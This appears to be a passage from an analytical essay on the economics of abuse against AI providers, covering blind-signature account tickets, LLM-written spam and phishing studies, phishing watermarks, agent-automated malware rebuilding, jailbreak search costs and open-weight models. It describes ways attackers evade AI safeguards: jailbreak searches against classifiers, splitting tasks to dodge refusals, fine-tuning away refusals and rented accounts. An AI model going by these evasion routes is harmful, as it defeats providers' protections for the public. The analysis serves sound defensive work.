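Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on AI security. Others think the law already leaves enough room. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have several legal routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors the more contentious question of how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

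Sharing jailbreaks or the details of fraudulent payment cards seems much easier to defend, because it reveals nothing about prices and doesn't limit what anyone may sell. A shared list of banned customers is riskier, because a company could put a legitimate competitor on it, and AI companies compete with some of the firms they accuse of distillation. They could reduce that risk by having an outside body check the evidence before they add an organisation.

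American companies also have some protection under a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, but it was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The law may not cover distillation anyway, because a distiller's requests can be ordinary questions that only break a company's terms of service.

### Proving that a customer is one person

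People tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics. If a provider stores identity documents alongside these conversations, a thief or a government could use the records against its customers. Many honest people would rather not use such a service, and a dissident who used it might be in danger.

The provider doesn't need to know who a customer is, however, if its only aim is to stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts. It only needs to know that this person has not opened one before. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s, can separate the two questions. It could work as follows:

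1. A customer proves their identity to an issuer that already knows them, such as a bank or a post office.
2. The customer's phone chooses a random ticket number, m, and disguises it by multiplying it by a secret factor.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without learning m, and records that this customer has had their one ticket for the AI company.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on m.
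5. The customer gives the ticket to the AI company, which checks the signature and accepts each ticket once.

The issuer has a secret number d and two public ones, e and N, and all the calculations keep only the remainder after division by N. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power d. If the secret factor is r^e, then

(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

because the issuer has chosen e and d so that raising r to both powers gives r again. The phone divides by r and has m^d, the signature on m.

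Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. For ticket 5 and r = 2, the phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer signs this and returns 28, which the phone divides by r to get 14. The AI company calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 33, so the signature matches the ticket. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the ticket later, even if it compares records with the AI company. Numbers this small are far from safe, so real systems use ones hundreds of digits long and add further protection against forgery.

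Under such a scheme, a campaign with 30,000 accounts would need 30,000 people's tickets. But the AI company and the issuer would have to decide how often to issue new ones. If everyone got a new ticket each month, a banned operator could return the next month. If everyone got only one, a wrongly banned customer could return only by winning an appeal. The tickets would also make it harder for companies to warn each other, because a ticket for one company reveals nothing about the same person's ticket for another. Companies could share more only if customers gave up some of that privacy.

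People without identity documents need another way to get an account. A provider could accept a small deposit, or let a school, library or charity vouch for them. Douceur's result on vouching implies that a few corrupt organisations could create any number of identities. The provider can limit the damage by capping the number of accounts each organisation can vouch for and closing them all if many turn out to be fraudulent, though this would also punish the organisation's honest users. It can also offer people without documents a basic service and ask for proof of identity only when they want high limits or help with sensitive work.

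### Stolen and rented identities

Any check that ties accounts to people gives operators a reason to use other people's identities. A weak check would add almost nothing to the cost of a campaign, since getting a fake social media account verified can cost only a few cents. Stronger checks cost more to defeat, but some criminals still obtain bank cards in other people's names.

If a provider allowed only one account per identity, some victims of identity theft would find out when they tried to sign up. But victims who never use AI services would have no reason to notice, so their identities would be the most useful to steal.

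Renting is harder to stop, because the owner of the identity cooperates and nobody complains. Suppose an operator pays people $10 each to open an account and hand it over. Someone who relies on the service for work would be foolish to accept, since they could lose their own access in a ban, but someone who has never used it loses nothing. An operator who wants 30,000 accounts would still have to recruit 30,000 people for $300,000, any of whom might report the offer, whereas a person who wants one forbidden answer would need to rent only one account.

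## Where do generative models change the balance between attacker and defender?

Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but accounts are only one of an attacker's costs. The break-even condition for spam, v × p > c + R / n, compares what an attempt earns with what it costs. Generative models, which write text and code on request, change several terms in this condition, mostly in the attacker's favor.

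### Spam that a model writes

Storm's computers varied their emails by filling in a template, so the emails still shared a structure. A large language model (LLM) can rewrite the whole message for each recipient. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attackers use LLMs this way. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of spam and other malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

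Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email, but people almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If a detector attributes one of those older emails to a model, it is almost certainly wrong. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the older emails and 41% of recent ones. Models then wrote about 40% of the recent ones, or more if the detector misses some. Hao and colleagues calibrated three detectors on the older emails and also tested them on emails they had generated with models.

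All three detectors showed a steady rise in model-written email after ChatGPT's release. Based on the most precise detector, models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025 and at least 14% of the emails in business email compromise, where a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

Some of the spam emails were reworded versions of a single message. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), attackers seem to test which wording gets past filters and attracts the most clicks, much as marketers do. The model-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but sounded no more urgent than the others. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, not to change their strategy.

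The study covers only emails that Barracuda caught, so it can't show whether model-written spam gets past filters more often. If it does, the true share of spam written by models is higher than 51%. Even a perfect detector of model-written text would not make a good spam filter, because many honest people now use models to improve their emails.

Rewording at this scale defeats fingerprints of the text. By Hall's formula, a shared list would need about 115,000 reporting users to have a 90% chance of stopping a mailing with 10,000 versions. If every recipient gets a different text, matching the wording is useless.

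Scam websites have the same advantage. *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes scammers who use models to produce dozens or hundreds of different pages, which makes rules based on particular phrases less effective. Some scammers left the model's apologies in the pages, including one for failing to reach the requested word count. Software can easily remove such phrases, so Securelist recommends examining a page's structure and technical details as well.

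### Emails written for one person

Models can also raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Phishing emails try to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful link, and they work better when they mention the reader's job or interests. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested whether software could personalize emails for about 7,700 people at a university, as part of the university's phishing training. The software looked up public information about each person, and models running on the researchers' own computers wrote the emails.

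| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person or a model | 3.9% |
| Personalised by software | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

The people who clicked most had only a small or medium amount of public information about them, so the method doesn't depend on famous targets. An older laboratory test with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), also found that people using a method based on psychology wrote more persuasive emails than a model did alone.

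Personalising an email with models cost about 3 cents, or 30 cents per click. A person earning $15 an hour and spending ten minutes on each email would cost about $10 per click.

Whether personalising an email is worth 3 cents depends on what a click earns. Personalised emails got 6.1 more clicks per 100 than generic ones, so each extra click cost about 49 cents. The advertiser's half of Storm's pharmacy sales came to 13 cents per visitor, so personalising those emails would have lost money. It would be profitable for a criminal who can use one stolen password to enter a company's network. But the study measured only clicks, and a criminal still has to get something from the people who click.

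### Marking what a model writes

*Paladin*, a paper by Pang, Meng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, looks for new clues to phishing, because model-written emails lack the clumsy language that older detectors partly relied on. A large model can still judge whether an email is phishing, but running one on every email costs too much.

The proposal concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Before releasing such a model, the developer would train it to put a hidden tag in any phishing text it writes. The tag is kept secret so that attackers can't easily find and remove it. The training limits how much the model's ordinary writing worsens, how far its parameters move and how much its answers change.

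Pang and colleagues tried this on three widely used models and simulated attackers who used jailbreaks or trained the model further. They report over 90% accuracy in detecting the phishing, and 85% with the less visible kind of tag. Detection took about 1% of the time that comparable methods needed.

A mail provider couldn't block messages on that evidence alone. If one email in 1,000 were phishing and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, fewer than one in a hundred flagged emails would be phishing. The scheme also works only if attackers use a tagged model. They could use an older, untagged model instead, or have an untagged model reword the text.

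### Automatic rebuilding

When defenders learn to recognise a piece of malicious software, its owners have to write a new one. In the break-even condition, the cost of writing it is part of R, the cost of replacing what defenders block. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September 2026, the same one that stole data through hotel networks, had largely automated this rewriting. Its AI agents checked whether known security products detected its software. If any did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until none did.

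Other agents registered web domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails. People mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory". In an example with invented figures, a tool works for ten days before security products recognise it, and a programmer then takes twenty days to replace it, so the attackers have a working tool a third of the time. If agents could replace it in an hour, the attackers would have one more than 99% of the time. Even if defenders learned to recognise each version in a day, the attackers would still have a working tool 96% of the time. Defenders would do better to look for something the attackers can't change, such as the act of copying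 stored passwords.

Google has since found an attack that needed even less human help. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes agents that examined security fixes in widely used software, worked out what flaw each one corrected and attacked systems that had not installed the fix. Google believes no person took part in any stage. The attackers used both leading companies' models and models on their own machines. Such agents are fast but leave obvious traces.

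Automatic rebuilding works best when attackers can test in private. They can buy a security product and run it on their own computers as often as they like. A model provider's classifiers run on the provider's servers, so every test is a request that the provider can record. Testers made 198,000 attempts to find one serious jailbreak against Anthropic's final system. If the provider closed an account after 100 blocked attempts, the same search would use nearly 2,000 accounts, which would cost about $10,000 at $5 each. Agents make the search less laborious, but they don't reduce the number of accounts needed unless they also search more efficiently.

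The espionage group also rebuilt its software with Claude, so Anthropic could see the work in progress, whereas Brightmail saw spam only after spammers had sent it.

### When one success is enough

A filter that stops 99% of messages would ruin most spammers, who depend on volume, but someone who wants one dangerous answer from a model can keep trying. If a filter independently stops each attempt with probability s, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

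1 − s^k

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1.0% | 6,931 |

The provider also has to count everyone's attempts together. If fifty people each try 100 times, there is a 39% chance that at least one attempt gets through the 99.99% filter. Mail providers can judge a filter by how much spam it lets through on average, but when an answer could help kill many people, the chance of even one success matters more.

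Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier recognises a disguise, a hundred variations of it may all fail, while a new disguise may work the first time. The provider can use this by storing failed attempts and learning from them, as TwinGate did.

The provider can also limit attempts by closing accounts, for example after three blocked attempts. With the 99% filter, each account then has about a 3% chance of getting the answer before it is closed, so an attacker needs about 34 accounts on average. That costs about $170 at $5 per account and $1,700 at $50. Someone who values the answer at $1,000 would pay $170 but not $1,700. Account checks can therefore deter even a person who wants a single answer, if the filter is strong and the bans are fast.

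Some honest people would lose their accounts too. Anthropic's final system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. If those refusals fell at random, about 1.4% of honest people who sent 1,000 requests would get three or more. In practice, chemists and security workers would get refusals far more often than everyone else.

### Leaving for a model that nobody monitors

An attacker whom a provider refuses or bans can switch to an open-weight model and run it without an account that anyone could close. Further training can also remove the model's refusals. Card fraud has no close equivalent, because criminals can't run a private card network that shops will accept.

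Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, which run only on their providers' servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding, for each open-weight model, when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison of computer security skills.

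| Open-weight model | What was measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General ability, December 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3, the best at computer security | Computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after Epoch AI's measurement. It was 64 days behind at release, and the gap grew to 93 days by 3 December because it is counted from the date a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at about 4.4 months for long tasks, and found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader.

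A provider's safeguards can therefore delay access to a dangerous ability for some months, until an open-weight model has it too. Defenders can use the delay to find and fix weaknesses, but some harmful work is already possible without a closed model. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release.

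Real attackers are using such models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers combine widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Anthropic found this kind of reseller network running thousands of fraudulent accounts. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each route.

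Bans can still reduce harm when attackers switch to an open-weight model, if that model is worse at the task. Suppose a break-in is worth $1,000 to a criminal, who has a 30% chance of success with a closed model and 20% with an open one. The closed model is worth an extra $100 per attempt, so the criminal should switch once the provider's checks add more than $100 to the cost of each attempt. The checks then prevent a third of the successful break-ins. If the open model catches up, they prevent none, however well the provider detects misuse. Until then, switching leaves the criminal worse off, as changing banks did for spammers.

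Illicit distillers have less to gain by switching to open-weight models, because they want answers better than their own models can give, and their competitors can download the same open-weight models. They can still move to another closed provider. Several companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation also publish open-weight models, including Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). It is unclear how much distillation contributed to these models, but if it contributed a lot, preventing it would also delay attackers' access to strong models that nobody monitors.

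### What a provider can do with its own product

A model provider produces what the attacker wants, so it can refuse, shorten or delay the answer, whereas a mail provider can't stop a spammer's computer from composing messages.

A delay on each request slows a heavy user much more than a light one. Ten seconds per request hardly matters to somebody who asks five questions, but it adds nearly 14 hours to a sequence of 5,000 requests. A provider could slow a suspicious account this way while investigators review it, and a mistaken delay would do far less harm than a mistaken ban. An attacker could avoid the delay by sending requests in parallel through many accounts, but this would cost more and give a graph-based detector more to find. Honest customers who run long tasks would also notice the delay.

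The provider can also put stricter safeguards on its strongest models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of its Fable and Mythos models to carry out harmful computer tasks. Only one case in its September report involved these models, and that was illicit distillation. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Mythos came out only in April, so attackers had less time to misuse it. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it found.

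Models can also work as reviewers. In the 2024 phishing study, four language models were good at detecting malicious intent in emails, even when it wasn't obvious. They were often slightly less accurate than people, but sometimes did better.

Reviewing costs more than attacking when attacks are rare, because the defender also has to check honest items. Suppose one email in 1,000 is a personalised attack and a model can review an email for a tenth of a cent. The mail provider spends $1 on reviews per attack, and the attacker spends 3 cents. If a cheap filter first cleared 95% of the mail, the reviews would cost about 5 cents per attack. A model provider is better placed, because many customers pay for their requests and checks can be cheap. Anthropic's final classifier system costs about 1% as much as running the model.

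Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about mistakes. After two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, according to Otto, and most didn't work. That hardly matters to attackers, who need only one working program. A defender's agent that was wrong most of the time would keep shutting down healthy systems and banning honest customers. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues more generally that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. A senior NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet reliable enough.

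### Which campaigns benefit most

Generative models have probably changed bulk spam the least. Writing was already a small part of its cost, and the most durable defences rely on the sender's record, which a model can't change. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts a similar pattern for attacks on computers, with AI probably increasing their speed and scale without changing what attackers want.

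Generative models have changed personalised phishing more. A person used to have to spend time on every target, but software can now do a cruder version of that work for a few cents. Each message is different, so a mail provider has no copies to compare, though it can still check the sender's identity and the link.

Attackers and providers can both easily generate variations of a shared jailbreak. A provider can turn 30 examples into 4,000 to train a classifier, and attackers can disguise a request in as many ways. But attackers need accounts to test their variations, while the provider can generate its own and train on them without anyone's permission. The provider therefore has the advantage against shared jailbreaks, as long as it keeps the details of its classifiers secret and updates them quickly.

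Providers also have an advantage against illicit distillation, at least compared with other campaigns. The distiller needs many answers from a particular model, and the provider controls how many each account gets. Distillers can use models to write varied, ordinary-looking requests, so the wording will probably become a weaker clue, but limits on accounts still apply whatever the requests look like.

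It is harder to judge which side gains when attackers split a task into parts. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a weak local model divided up the work and reassembled the answers. As open-weight models improve, a local model will be able to do more of the parts itself and send the provider fewer requests, leaving the provider less evidence to combine. But refusing requests would not have prevented the parts that the local model can do itself.

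The provider is weakest against someone who wants a single dangerous answer, and its protection lasts only until an open-weight model can give the same answer. After that, the remaining defences are where people would use the answer. For attacks on computers, these are the victims' own systems, and the NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.
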